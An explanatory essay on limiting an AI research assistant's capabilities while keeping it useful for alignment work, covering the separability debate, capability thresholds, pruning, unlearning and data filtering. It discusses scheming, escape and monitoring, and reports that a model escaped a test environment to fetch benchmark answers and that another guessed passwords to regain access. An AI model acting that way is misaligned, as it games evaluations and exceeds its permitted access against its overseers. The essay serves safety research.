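The author is about 70% confident that any AI with enough thinking power to solve alignment also has enough to outwit humanity. A practical argument is that even if a safe but sufficient level of capability exists, the range is narrow, today's tools are too imprecise to reach it, and competing companies would exceed it.

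An alignment researcher whose scenario the author had criticised conceded that an AI too weak to rebel could not do all safety work, because an AI entrusted with all of it could take over almost by definition. But the researcher thought people might still get a lot of useful labour out of weaker systems while keeping them under control, and could use it to align systems somewhat more capable than top human experts. The weaker systems might know that their goals conflicted with their developers' goals and still have no way to act on their own.

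The researcher also questioned the third premise, arguing that an AI doing safety research needs only to pursue the intended aims reliably. That is much less than sharing human values in full, and the researcher thought dedicated work might achieve it. The author replied that nobody can engineer specific goals into any AI, weak or strong, so a weaker AI is no easier to align.

They also disagree about how much partial progress is worth. Another commenter compared alignment to an excavation. Many small jobs add up if the ground is all sand, but if there is bedrock underneath, AI labour may clear the sand and then stop at problems that need a breakthrough.

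The sycophancy project doesn't depend on whether useful and dangerous capability can be separated. The group wants one small model to flatter people less, and an assistant can achieve that without spending years thinking about the motives of AI systems, so the argument's first premise doesn't hold for this project. But the result may be worth less than it appears, because Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

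### Yudkowsky and limited systems

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He writes that he sees no way for everyone to retreat to safe, weak problems, because if one group restricts itself to weak AI, another will build something dangerous. In his view, a safe AI matters only if it can perform a "pivotal act", an action that stops everyone else from causing a catastrophe. He says nobody has named one that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform.

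*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* agrees that nobody has, but proposes that many institutions could together bring about the same result without any single decisive act. They would have to solve a great many coordination problems. Limited assistants could contribute to such a process even if none could do anything decisive alone.

A related exchange began with a write-up of a conversation in which Yudkowsky kept asking junior researchers what they wanted their aligned AI to do. Another established alignment researcher answered that AI should do many things, including writing software, helping with alignment and negotiating agreements between AI companies. This researcher found it plausible that many kinds of limited systems could greatly accelerate research and development, and thought Yudkowsky had weak grounds for his specific claims about what such systems could not do.

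A sceptical commenter asked why better coding help wouldn't just make dangerous AI arrive sooner. The researcher replied that the AI didn't have to be more useful for alignment than for other work, as long as it sped up safety efforts as much as it sped up dangerous technology.

Events since then have favoured Yudkowsky's critic on the narrower question of whether useful and dangerous capability can be separated. Anthropic reports that AI meaningfully accelerates its research, and judges that its models are very unlikely to cause serious harm through misaligned actions. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main objection, because a group that limits its own assistant doesn't limit anyone else's.

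### Research at the level of the best humans

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers the most ambitious goal, an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", borrowing Leike's comparison with a minimum viable product, the simplest version good enough to use.

Carlsmith argues that such a researcher is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the same research. Once built, it would work faster than people and in many copies. So if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also do it with automated researchers, probably sooner. Automated research might work even if people could not succeed alone. This is a good reason to prefer it to human labour alone, but it doesn't show that either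 would succeed.

He also expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could do top-level alignment research. It would probably need to eventually, to solve the alignment problem for itself. In the notation above, this means that

$$g_\tau \le g_{\text{escape}}$$

where $g_{\text{escape}}$ is the general ability at which an AI could escape. If Carlsmith is right, the danger does not arrive before the usefulness. But the two could arrive together, which is roughly what the LessWrong author expects. The inequality could also be false, since an AI might be excellent at hacking and persuasion while still having poor research judgement.

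Carlsmith considers other ways the research might be done safely, besides relying on the AI's weakness. The first AIs capable of this research might not scheme, because they might do the research in limited tasks, without long-term goals or much awareness of their situation. If they would scheme by default, developers might detect and prevent the scheming. As a last resort, developers might get good research from a scheming AI by checking its output rigorously and closing off every opportunity for serious harm. He finds this option scary and would want it to be temporary.

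He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He would automate that first, then use it to find better ways of checking the rest. Bowkis and colleagues criticise plans to automate a growing share of alignment research, and their concern about errors that reviewers miss applies most strongly to the later stages.

Carlsmith also thinks restraining AI capabilities remains extremely important. Automated alignment research could keep pace with automated AI development, which would reduce the need for long pauses. But doing this research frantically while AI was rapidly improving itself would be very dangerous, and developers might not give it enough time, staff or computing power.

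### The search for a middle range

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz drops the assumption that all capabilities rise together and imagines a space with one dimension for each. Some combinations are enough to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence, and some are enough to cause a catastrophe. Between these thresholds, there may be a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that are very good at some things and deliberately poor at others.

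Mateusz's best example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. It is very useful to biologists and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own. He also points out that language models were uneven in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses. This is weaker support because developers may fix an accidental weakness in the next model.

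For each use, he lists the capabilities a system needs and those it should not have. An assistant in a drug laboratory needs to understand the literature and design experiments, but should not be good at persuading people or able to copy itself elsewhere. A software agent needs to be good at software engineering, but should not be able to improve itself or deliberately plant security holes.

The second example shows where such lists fail. A programmer who can find and fix a subtle security hole can usually create one, so removing the dangerous skill would also remove a useful one. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when its beneficial and damaging capabilities are hard to separate, and gives software for life-critical systems as an example. Developers then have to limit what the system can do with its skills. He allows for this by assessing the whole system, including any monitoring, and by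 requiring that people can interrupt it before it does unacceptable damage.

He rules out bounded AI for alignment research as a whole, because people understand the field too poorly to reliably bound what the system might do. But he would allow it for subtasks that people can oversee or verify. Most of the sycophancy project meets this condition, because the group can itself rerun the experiments and score the retrained model.

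### When alignment research is AI research

AI research is the hardest skill to separate. To make the small model better at mathematics, the assistant would run the same kind of experiments that it runs to reduce sycophancy, but measured by a different score. Rank and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work.

In this domain, then, usefulness and danger are almost the same quantity. If they were identical, the group's two conditions would reduce to

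$$\tau \le U(m) < \delta_{\text{AI}}$$

where $\delta_{\text{AI}}$ is the danger threshold for AI research. The group can only go ahead if that threshold is above the task floor. It needs some distance between them, too, because the task floor concerns ordinary performance and the ceiling is the best performance anyone can elicit.

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* suggests that the ability to do good research may be both useful and dangerous. It considers the idea that AI is more likely to cause disaster by producing poor alignment research than by scheming. If so, the interests of alignment and capabilities researchers may converge. An AI that reasoned more reliably would make fewer mistakes about safety, but it would also be better at building stronger AI.

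### Anthropic's threshold and the verdict on Opus 5

Anthropic sets its danger threshold for AI research very high. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, a model crosses the threshold if either of these is true:

- Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
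- AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated AI research.

To judge the second, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it can attribute to AI.

On 24 July 2026, the company reported that Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold. Staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. Internal measures showed a meaningful acceleration but not a sustained doubling. The gains were mostly in engineering, such as writing and running code, and less in research judgement.

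A formula from computing called Amdahl's law shows why this matters. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineering takes up 40% of research time. Even if AI made it instantaneous, research would go only $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, times faster. If engineering took up 60%, making it ten times faster would more than double the overall pace, since $1/(0.4+0.06)$ is about 2.2. So a model could be extremely good at engineering without crossing the second part of the threshold, as long as people still had to supply most of the judgement.

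Anthropic's verdict depends heavily on its own judgement. The company used to give models research tasks and took a model's failure as evidence that it was below the threshold. But Opus 5 exceeds the top human standard on all but two of these tasks. On one task, it made a program run 449 times faster, where a 300-fold improvement represents about 40 hours of human work. Anthropic now relies on staff experience, its general capability index and internal measures of research speed. It publishes few of these measures, for competitive reasons.

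Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 was well below the level of its engineers, and that tests by the outside evaluator METR were consistent with this. It still judged the later Mythos 5.1 to be well below its researchers and engineers.

By this standard, the sycophancy group needs an assistant well below the dangerous level of capability. Its project is mostly engineering execution, and an assistant can be good enough for that without being able to replace a company's research staff. The margin is smaller for a project that depends on research judgement, such as assessing whether a new AI is scheming. An assistant that could do this reliably would have much of what Opus 5 lacks.

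The group should still be careful about borrowing the threshold. A sustained doubling of progress is only visible after it has begun, so it gives little warning. Whether a model reaches the threshold also depends on how many copies are running and on what hardware. An assistant with one GPU will hardly affect the pace of AI development, but someone who stole its weights could run thousands of copies.

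### What a ceiling would cost

A lower capability ceiling gives a larger safety margin but may slow the research. How much it slows the research depends on what is already holding the research back. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the main obstacles are structural barriers, not a lack of intelligence.

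The paper criticises a "big" version of the plan to automate alignment research. In this version, AI capability limits research productivity, so alignment work will speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues instead that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity, which more capable models would not supply by themselves.

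*Automation collapse* describes how safety assurance could still delay the research. If people validate automated alignment work through experiments, they will still have to do the safety assurance themselves, much as they would for methods written by humans. A more capable assistant might then only add to the results waiting to be checked.

If the position paper is right, a ceiling on the assistant's capability shouldn't slow research much. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unrestricted assistant does its share of the work ten times faster than people, while a limited one does it three times faster.

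| Share of the work the assistant does | Overall speed-up, unrestricted | Overall speed-up, limited | Loss of pace from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times | 1.25 times | 9% |
| 90% | 5.26 times | 2.50 times | 52% |

The ceiling slows a project only a little when people and institutions account for most of the time, but it halves the pace when the assistant does nearly everything. The sycophancy project is closer to the second case, because an automatic score lets the assistant run one experiment after another without waiting for anyone. A ceiling would slow it more than it would slow a safety assessment that needed months of human review.

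The calculation assumes that the limited assistant is still capable enough for the task. If it isn't, it may produce nothing usable, however well organised the institution is. Capability ceilings could also hold back more work in the future, because capability would become the bottleneck if AI companies hired enough reviewers and removed the other barriers.

### Speeding up the skills that alignment needs

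Some researchers would rather widen the gap by improving the skills that alignment research especially needs, such as philosophy and conceptual reasoning. An assistant with these skills could meet the task floor with less general ability, and handing work to a less capable system is safer. In the notation above, they hope to lower $g_\tau$ without lowering any $g_d$.

Critics doubt that anyone can separate useful capability from dangerous capability. AI research needs good conceptual reasoning and reliable judgement on questions with no answer key. Training models on logic problems has improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking models to think step by step helped lead to today's reasoning models, which are better at many things, although it had looked like a harmless way to bring out existing ability.

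The critics also object that faster AI progress leaves less time for work that is hard to hurry, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify one. They would rather work on making AI trustworthy, because they think a brilliant AI alignment researcher would be of limited use if people couldn't trust it. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) had already argued that people who see a serious risk of catastrophe from unaligned AI should demand much stronger evidence than usual before speeding up AI progress.

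One defender replies that narrow improvements are often possible. A speaker of Ainu, a rare language, could train a model to debate ethics in Ainu without making it better at debating ethics in general. Training might also help a model use its existing reasoning skills in philosophy. Carlsmith adds that companies already spend so much on advancing AI that safety researchers would probably make little difference to the pace.

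Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover skills that companies aren't trying to develop. For example, a safety researcher might train a model to find flaws in the measures used to control AI. This would help researchers fix the flaws, but it might also help a model escape. Since few others are working on this skill, one project could make a large difference.

The Ainu example shows that some skills are separable, but philosophy may be more closely tied to AI research than a language is. A direct test would be to train a model on philosophical reasoning and measure whether it also gets better at AI research. The sycophancy group doesn't need to take this risk, because Opus 4.8 can already do most of its project.

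### Sorting the hazardous skills

The group can reasonably go ahead if it accepts a danger threshold for AI research well above the level its task requires, and can make the assistant much worse at biology and computer intrusion without damaging its programming. Other skills are only partly separable from the task. Carlsmith acknowledges that alignment research may require AI to engage with dangerous subjects, including human psychology, game theory and computer security. He thinks the added risk is worth taking, partly because pre-training has already exposed leading models to these subjects, but that reason is weaker for a group that can choose what its assistant learns.

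The table sorts the skills by how much the sycophancy project needs them.

| Hazardous skill | What the project needs | How much it needs the skill | What the group can limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making biological weapons | Enough everyday medicine to recognise dangerous advice | Hardly at all | Specialist knowledge |
| Breaking into computers | Ordinary programming and debugging | A little | Knowledge of how to exploit flaws |
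| Copying itself to other machines | Moving model files and starting jobs on the group's own machines | Partly | Network access and permissions |
| Manipulating people | Recognising flattery and evasive answers, and writing examples of them | Largely | Contact with people outside the project |
| Deceiving its overseers | Understanding how a model could pass a sycophancy test without improving | Largely | Opportunities to alter tests or hide results |
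| Making AI more capable | Designing, running and interpreting training experiments | Almost wholly | Computing power, number of copies and choice of projects |

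## Building a model that keeps only the needed skills

A list of hazardous skills is never complete, because nobody can foresee every harmful use of a capable model. The group could instead list the skills its research needs and build an assistant that has only those. The assistant would then lack even the hazardous skills that nobody thought of, but it would also lack any useful skill that the group forgot to list.

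The group could train such a model from scratch on narrow data, prune a general model (delete the parts the task doesn't use), or use distillation, which here means training a smaller model to imitate a general one on chosen tasks.

### Training from scratch on narrow data

Narrow training looks like the cleanest method because a model has little chance to learn a subject it never sees in training. One drawback is that a model may be able to learn some skills only by learning simpler ones first. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with an artificial task based on parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones.

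Each input has control bits, which indicate the skill to use, and task bits, which are the data. In a small version with two control bits and six task bits, the task bits might be 100110. The right answer is 1 for odd and 0 for even.

| Control bits | Skill | Answer for 100110 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Parity of the first three task bits | 1 |
| 01 | Parity of the last three task bits | 0 |
| 11 | Parity of all six task bits | 1 |

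The last row is a composite skill. A network that has both simple skills can combine their answers to get the composite answer, since an odd number plus an even number is odd, but a network trained only on composite examples has to find all six relevant bits at once.

The real experiment used 64 task bits. Each of four simple skills depended on four of them, so the composite skill depended on 16, and the networks had to discover which ones. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple skills and the composite one, and 27 learned the composite skill within two billion samples, typically within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite skill alone, and none learned it within two billion samples.

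There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks compute the simple parities in their first layer and combine them in the second. Consistent with this, networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

The parity result is weak evidence about research skills. Parity is an extreme case because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than guessing, so training gives no signal that it is close. Most research skills allow partial success, such as a program that works except for one bug. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad body of text.

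The "broad" mix was also fairly narrow, containing only the composite skill and its four ingredients. So the experiment supports training a model on a skill's prerequisites rather than on everything. The prerequisites for designing experiments probably include programming, statistics and careful reading, but nobody has a full list. A group that left one out might see the training fail without knowing why.

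Work on real language models also supports training on broad data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, compares ways of specialising models in chemistry, music and mathematical proof. Mixing the specialist text into general pre-training worked better than saving it for fine-tuning. In subjects far from ordinary web text, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a conventionally pre-trained model with three billion. This makes a small specialist more realistic, but it is still trained on the general text, including any dangerous material in it.

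### Pruning a general model

If broad training is hard to avoid, the group could start with a general model and delete what it doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues score each part of a network, such as a neuron, by how much its removal changes the network's error on the wanted task:

$$s_g = \left| L_N(\theta) - L_N(\theta_{-g}) \right|$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of weights, $\theta_{-g}$ is the same set with part $g$'s weights changed to zero, and $L_N$ is the average error on the narrow task. The method removes the lowest-scoring parts first, then trains the remaining parts on the narrow task to recover lost performance.

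The score doesn't reflect what else a part does, so a neuron that serves both a wanted and an unwanted skill gets a high score and stays. To see how much this matters, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate composite parity skills and tried to keep only one. They pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore the wanted skill. In many networks, a little retraining could then restore some of the unwanted skill too. In some networks, pruning did remove the unwanted skill. How entangled the skills were depended on each network's random starting weights.

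They got better results by training the network further before pruning it, with a penalty called the group lasso. The network now has to minimise

$$L_N(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

The square root measures the size of the weights in one part, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes that size. A part survives only if it reduces the error on the wanted task by more than its penalty, so parts that serve only the unwanted skill shrink toward zero. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune more heavily, and they could not restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The training seems to have actually removed the skill, though the network was very small and the task was artificial.

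### Distillation, and a comparison on Python

In distillation, the small model, or student, learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher gives to every possible next word. Suppose a line of code breaks off and the teacher gives one continuation 70% and another 20%. Ordinary training would show the student only the word that actually came next, whereas distillation also teaches it that the other one was reasonable. The training minimises the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

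$$L_{\text{distil}} = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Distilling only on chosen material gives the student little opportunity to learn the teacher's other skills.

Michaud and colleagues compared the three methods on predicting Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and retrained it on Python. They trained other models from scratch, and distilled the larger Llama-3.1-8B into new student models. Pruning did much better than either alternative for a given final size and amount of Python data.

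The comparison gives pruning an advantage, because the pruned model kept much of what it had learned in pre-training while the students started from random weights. A student with some general training might have done better. What the pruned model kept may also include the hazardous skills, which is a drawback for safety. Michaud and colleagues tested the Python models only on Python, so nobody knows how narrow their skills were.

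Michaud and colleagues found that, after retraining, a model with randomly chosen parts removed did about as well as one that had lost its lowest-scoring parts. This suggests that the pruned models were not very narrow. If there were a separate set of "Python neurons", random deletion should have done lasting harm. But the result may also reflect poor scoring. On large models, the researchers had to estimate the scores, and for one of the two kinds of part they removed, the estimates barely correlated with the true effect of removal.

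### What pruned models can still do

In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed a quarter of Llama3-8B to make versions specialised in particular languages. The average score in the chosen languages fell by about a sixth, from 46.7 to 38.9, and the general score fell by about a fifth, from 64.1 to 51.4. The models therefore became smaller without becoming much narrower. This was a good result for Zhao and colleagues, who wanted to preserve general ability.

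The skills separate better in some very large models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, has 256 experts per layer. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave it 25 examples from one domain and kept the 128 experts in each layer that contributed most. The table gives the pruned models' percentage scores without any retraining.

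| Version of DeepSeek-R1 | Competition mathematics | Coding | Medical exams | Operating a computer as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1 | 63.3 | 92.7 | 40.5 |
| Pruned for mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 3.5 |
| Pruned for coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| Pruned for science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 75.9 | 4.2 |

Each version kept its own skill and lost much of the others. The coding version would make a poor research assistant because it lost more than half its ability to act as an agent. When Dong and colleagues chose the experts using several domains together, the pruned model kept over 90% of the original's average performance, including 34.2% on the agent tasks. So the group would need to choose experts using records of whole research projects, not just samples of code.

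The medical scores suggest that pruning a model for one skill can also preserve neighbouring skills. A model pruned for science did far better on medical exams than one pruned for mathematics, even though it wasn't pruned to keep medical skills. *PreMoE* (2025) finds that in DeepSeek-R1, different domains' top two experts overlap by only 4 to 16%, but their top 128 overlap by 80 to 86%. Most of the experts kept when pruning for one domain therefore matter to other domains too. Deleting whole experts may also be too crude, since *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds the specialisation in particular neurons within and across experts.

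Developers can make a model easier to divide by planning for it in pre-training. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model in which all the text in a document had to use experts from the same limited pool, though different documents could use different pools. Since a document usually stays on one subject, groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as health or politics. Keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts lowered scores on tests in the chosen subject by about one percentage point, compared with more than ten for a standard model trained on the same data.

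Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the model's biomedical experts where misuse is a concern, but they did not test whether this would remove the knowledge. Their model, which solved only 12% of a set of school mathematics problems, is also far too weak to run experiments.

### Forgetting everything except the retain set

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, leave the network whole and change its weights. Most unlearning methods start from a forget set, a collection of examples of what the model should lose. Exclusive Unlearning needs only a retain set, and tries to remove everything else. It minimises

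$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a text $x$. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the texts in the retain set more likely. In the first term, the model generates its own text and the training makes that text less likely. This term is lowest when the model considers every possible next word equally likely, which is a uniform distribution. The balance between the terms, $\lambda$, was 0.6 in the experiment described below.

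Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four words. If it gives one of them a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the first term is about −0.17. If it gives each word 25%, the term is about −1.39, the lowest possible value. A model that gives every word the same probability produces gibberish on the subject.

The model's own text is useful here because it reflects the model's knowledge. Sasaki and colleagues used the model to generate both user questions and answers, which worked better than using Wikipedia text. The range of questions mattered a lot. When they shortened the generated questions from 64 tokens to 16 (a token is a word or part of one), the jailbreak success rate rose from zero to 33%.

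Unlearning with a medical retain set lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score on medical multiple-choice questions from 36.7% to 36.1%. It lowered the share of jailbreak attempts that produced a harmful answer from 52.5% to 0.0%. Unlearning 40,000 listed examples of harmful material in the same model left the jailbreak rate at 21.0%, so specifying what to keep gave much better protection against attacks that nobody had listed. The small drop in the medical score is not very impressive, because 36.7% is not far above guessing. A model with seven billion parameters, which started with a higher medical score, fell from 50.6% to 47.5%.

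Harmless skills disappeared too. The smaller model's score on school mathematics fell from 13.1% to 0.5%. But the unlearning was less thorough on topics close to the retain set, and the model could still respond to some general questions about health and biology. This would worry a group that wanted its assistant to know everyday medicine but not how to make a pathogen.

Sasaki and colleagues also tried training without the general model, starting from random weights and training only on 40,000 examples from the retain set. The scores were close to zero, and the medical version mostly repeated words such as "the". This shows how much the method relies on what the model learned in pre-training. It doesn't rule out narrow training on a larger scale, since 40,000 examples are far too few to learn English from.

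The unlearning was also easy to undo. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of the limited models on 400 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, the attack success rate rose back to about 40%. They conclude that the training had suppressed the harmful capabilities without fully erasing them, and recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards. The sycophancy group would have to finish all other training of the assistant before limiting it. They would also have to protect the weights, because a thief could undo the limit without any dangerous data.

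### Training a model to plan experiments

The methods so far try to take skills away. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) instead train Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for one research task. Given a proposal for an alignment project, the model writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The experiment must take one researcher about a week, and the plan must specify the models, data and measurements exactly and explain what the experiment would teach. They used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing, all from two programmes for alignment researchers.

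Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for a human expert, writing a report on each plan and scoring the plan from 0 to 100, where 50 is the level of a median alignment researcher. Reinforcement learning directly on these scores raised Haiku's average by 18 points, but took up to about 100,000 graded plans, more than any group of human experts could grade. Ye and Benton looked for methods that needed fewer graded plans, and calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR) as the share of the 18-point gain that a method achieved.

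Having Haiku grade its own plans recovered 39% of the gap. After a few hundred training steps, though, the grader's scores kept rising while the expert's fell. Giving the grader a detailed marking scheme based on the expert's reports did no better. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's full reports, and continually updating it with reports on Haiku's latest plans, recovered the whole gap with a tenth as many expert grades.

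This is encouraging for using small models to plan research, which is one of the harder tasks to automate. But the only evidence that the plans improved is Opus's favorable evaluation, and nobody carried them out.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, to write research plans, which were graded using checklists extracted from published papers. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals, though they found the new plans less feasible and less clear to carry out. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) refined this method by taking the question from a paper's aims and background and the checklist from its methods and experiments, so the model can't score well by paraphrasing the question.

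Training of this kind seems to add a skill, or bring out one the model already had, without limiting the model to that skill. When Goel and colleagues trained a model only on medical research goals, its plans for machine learning also improved, by 15%. They suggest that the training may bring out planning abilities the model already had. If so, training a model to plan alignment experiments could also make it better at planning experiments in biology or ones that make AI more capable. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Ye and Benton tested for this.

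Narrow fine-tuning can even make a model more dangerous. To test Exclusive Unlearning, Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on mathematics with and without the method's forgetting term. Without it, the share of plainly harmful questions the model answered rose from 7% to 61%. With it, the share was zero. Fine-tuning alone had evidently weakened the model's refusals and left its harmful knowledge in place. A group that trains its assistant to plan experiments therefore still has to limit it afterwards.

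### What the sycophancy assistant would have to keep

For the sycophancy project, the retain set would need examples of every task the group gives the assistant, from searching the literature to interpreting results. It would also have to preserve the more basic skills those tasks depend on: enough English to tell a polite correction from an evasive agreement, enough statistics to tell a real improvement from noise, and the ability to work as an agent over many steps.

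The best examples would be complete records of similar projects, because separate samples of each skill might not preserve the ability to combine them. The group doesn't have Claude's weights, so it can't prune the model or make it unlearn skills. It would have to start with an open-weight model that can already do the job. None of the keep-only experiments described here required a model to complete a research project.

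General knowledge is the hardest thing to keep, because sycophancy can concern any subject, but a retain set that covers every subject leaves nothing to remove. The group can avoid much of this problem by having people write an answer key for the false claims in the test. The assistant then only has to compare each reply with the key, so it can recognise that the small model has agreed to a dangerous dose without knowing any medicine.

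## Leaving dangerous material out of training

The group may not be able to list every skill its assistant needs, but it can name some subjects the assistant does not need to know. Data filtering removes material on those subjects from the training data, so a jailbreak cannot extract facts the model never learned. The model also keeps the broad knowledge that keep-only methods tend to destroy.

Filtering training data is much better at keeping dangerous facts out of a model than at keeping out dangerous skills. The best evidence comes from biology for facts and from hacking for skills.

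### Building the filter

Developers first have to define the subject more precisely than "dangerous biology", so that a program can apply the definition to hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) started from 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected alongside WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and bioterrorism. The test covers knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless to publish, as a proxy for knowledge that is actually dangerous.

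The next step is to build a classifier, a program that separates hazardous documents from harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues used two stages. A large language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from the collection. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, so a cheap word search was enough to clear almost 92% of the text. The rest went to a small language model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a document was hazardous. The two-stage filter removes a document $x$ if

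$$k(x) \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad s(x) \ge t$$

where $k(x)$ is the number of listed terms in the document, $s(x)$ is the estimated probability and $t$ is the cut-off.

Lowering the filter's cut-off makes it remove more harmless documents (false positives), while raising it makes it miss more hazardous ones. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 of 100 million documents are hazardous.

| Cut-off | Hazardous documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Total removed | Harmless share of removals | Hazardous documents missed |
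|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 5.09 million | 98% | 1,000 |
| High | 90% | 0.5% | 0.59 million | 85% | 10,000 |

Most of the removed documents are harmless in both cases, because hazardous ones are rare. These false positives cluster in neighbouring subjects, so removing them does more damage than losing 5% of the text at random, which would do little. A filter aimed at virology will mostly remove harmless text about vaccines, infections and public health, from which an assistant would learn everyday medicine.

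O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their stronger filter skipped the second-stage classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.4% of the pre-training documents. On the smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training, the word search alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the two stages together removed 5.0%, so the classifier classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

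### What a filter misses

The second stage can clear a document that the word search flagged, but it can't catch one that the search missed. A hazardous paper could get through if it uses older terms or is in a language the word list doesn't cover.

Repetition makes a dangerous fact harder to filter out, because the same fact may appear in a paper, a review, a news story and a forum post. If a fact appears in 200 documents and the filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one copy gets through is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. One copy may not be enough for a small model to learn the fact, but larger models generally need fewer examples.

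A model may also work out what the filter withheld. A model trained on general chemistry and cell biology has many of the facts an expert would use to derive a missing step. Filtering is therefore probably less effective on a model that reasons well, as a good research assistant must. Hazardous information can also be spread over several documents that are each harmless on their own, and a classifier that judges one document at a time won't detect it.

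### Filtering tasks as well as text

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from tasks rather than documents, so developers also have to remove tasks that give the model practice in the hazardous skill. A task that rewards breaking into a test server is easy to spot, but a model can also use hacking to succeed at a task unrelated to security.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a closed test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic reports that when an early version of Claude Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service, it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A training task that rewarded either trick would unintentionally teach intrusion. Developers therefore need to check what each task is about, consider how a model might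 solve it, and close the shortcuts.

### Retraining and the unfiltered twin

Developers have to filter the data before the model learns from it, so to filter an existing model's pre-training data, they have to retrain the model from the start. The filtering itself takes little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues processed their whole collection in about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

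To measure the filter's effect, developers also need an unfiltered model with the same design and amount of training. Otherwise they can't tell whether a low score in biology comes from the filter or from the model's general weakness. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models had less text available, so the researchers used some of it twice to reach the same total.

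Training a twin doubles the cost, which is hard to justify for a leading model. A developer could compare small twins instead, but would have to assume the result holds for a much larger model. That assumption is doubtful if larger models need fewer examples and are better at inferring what is missing.

### What the filtered models had not learned

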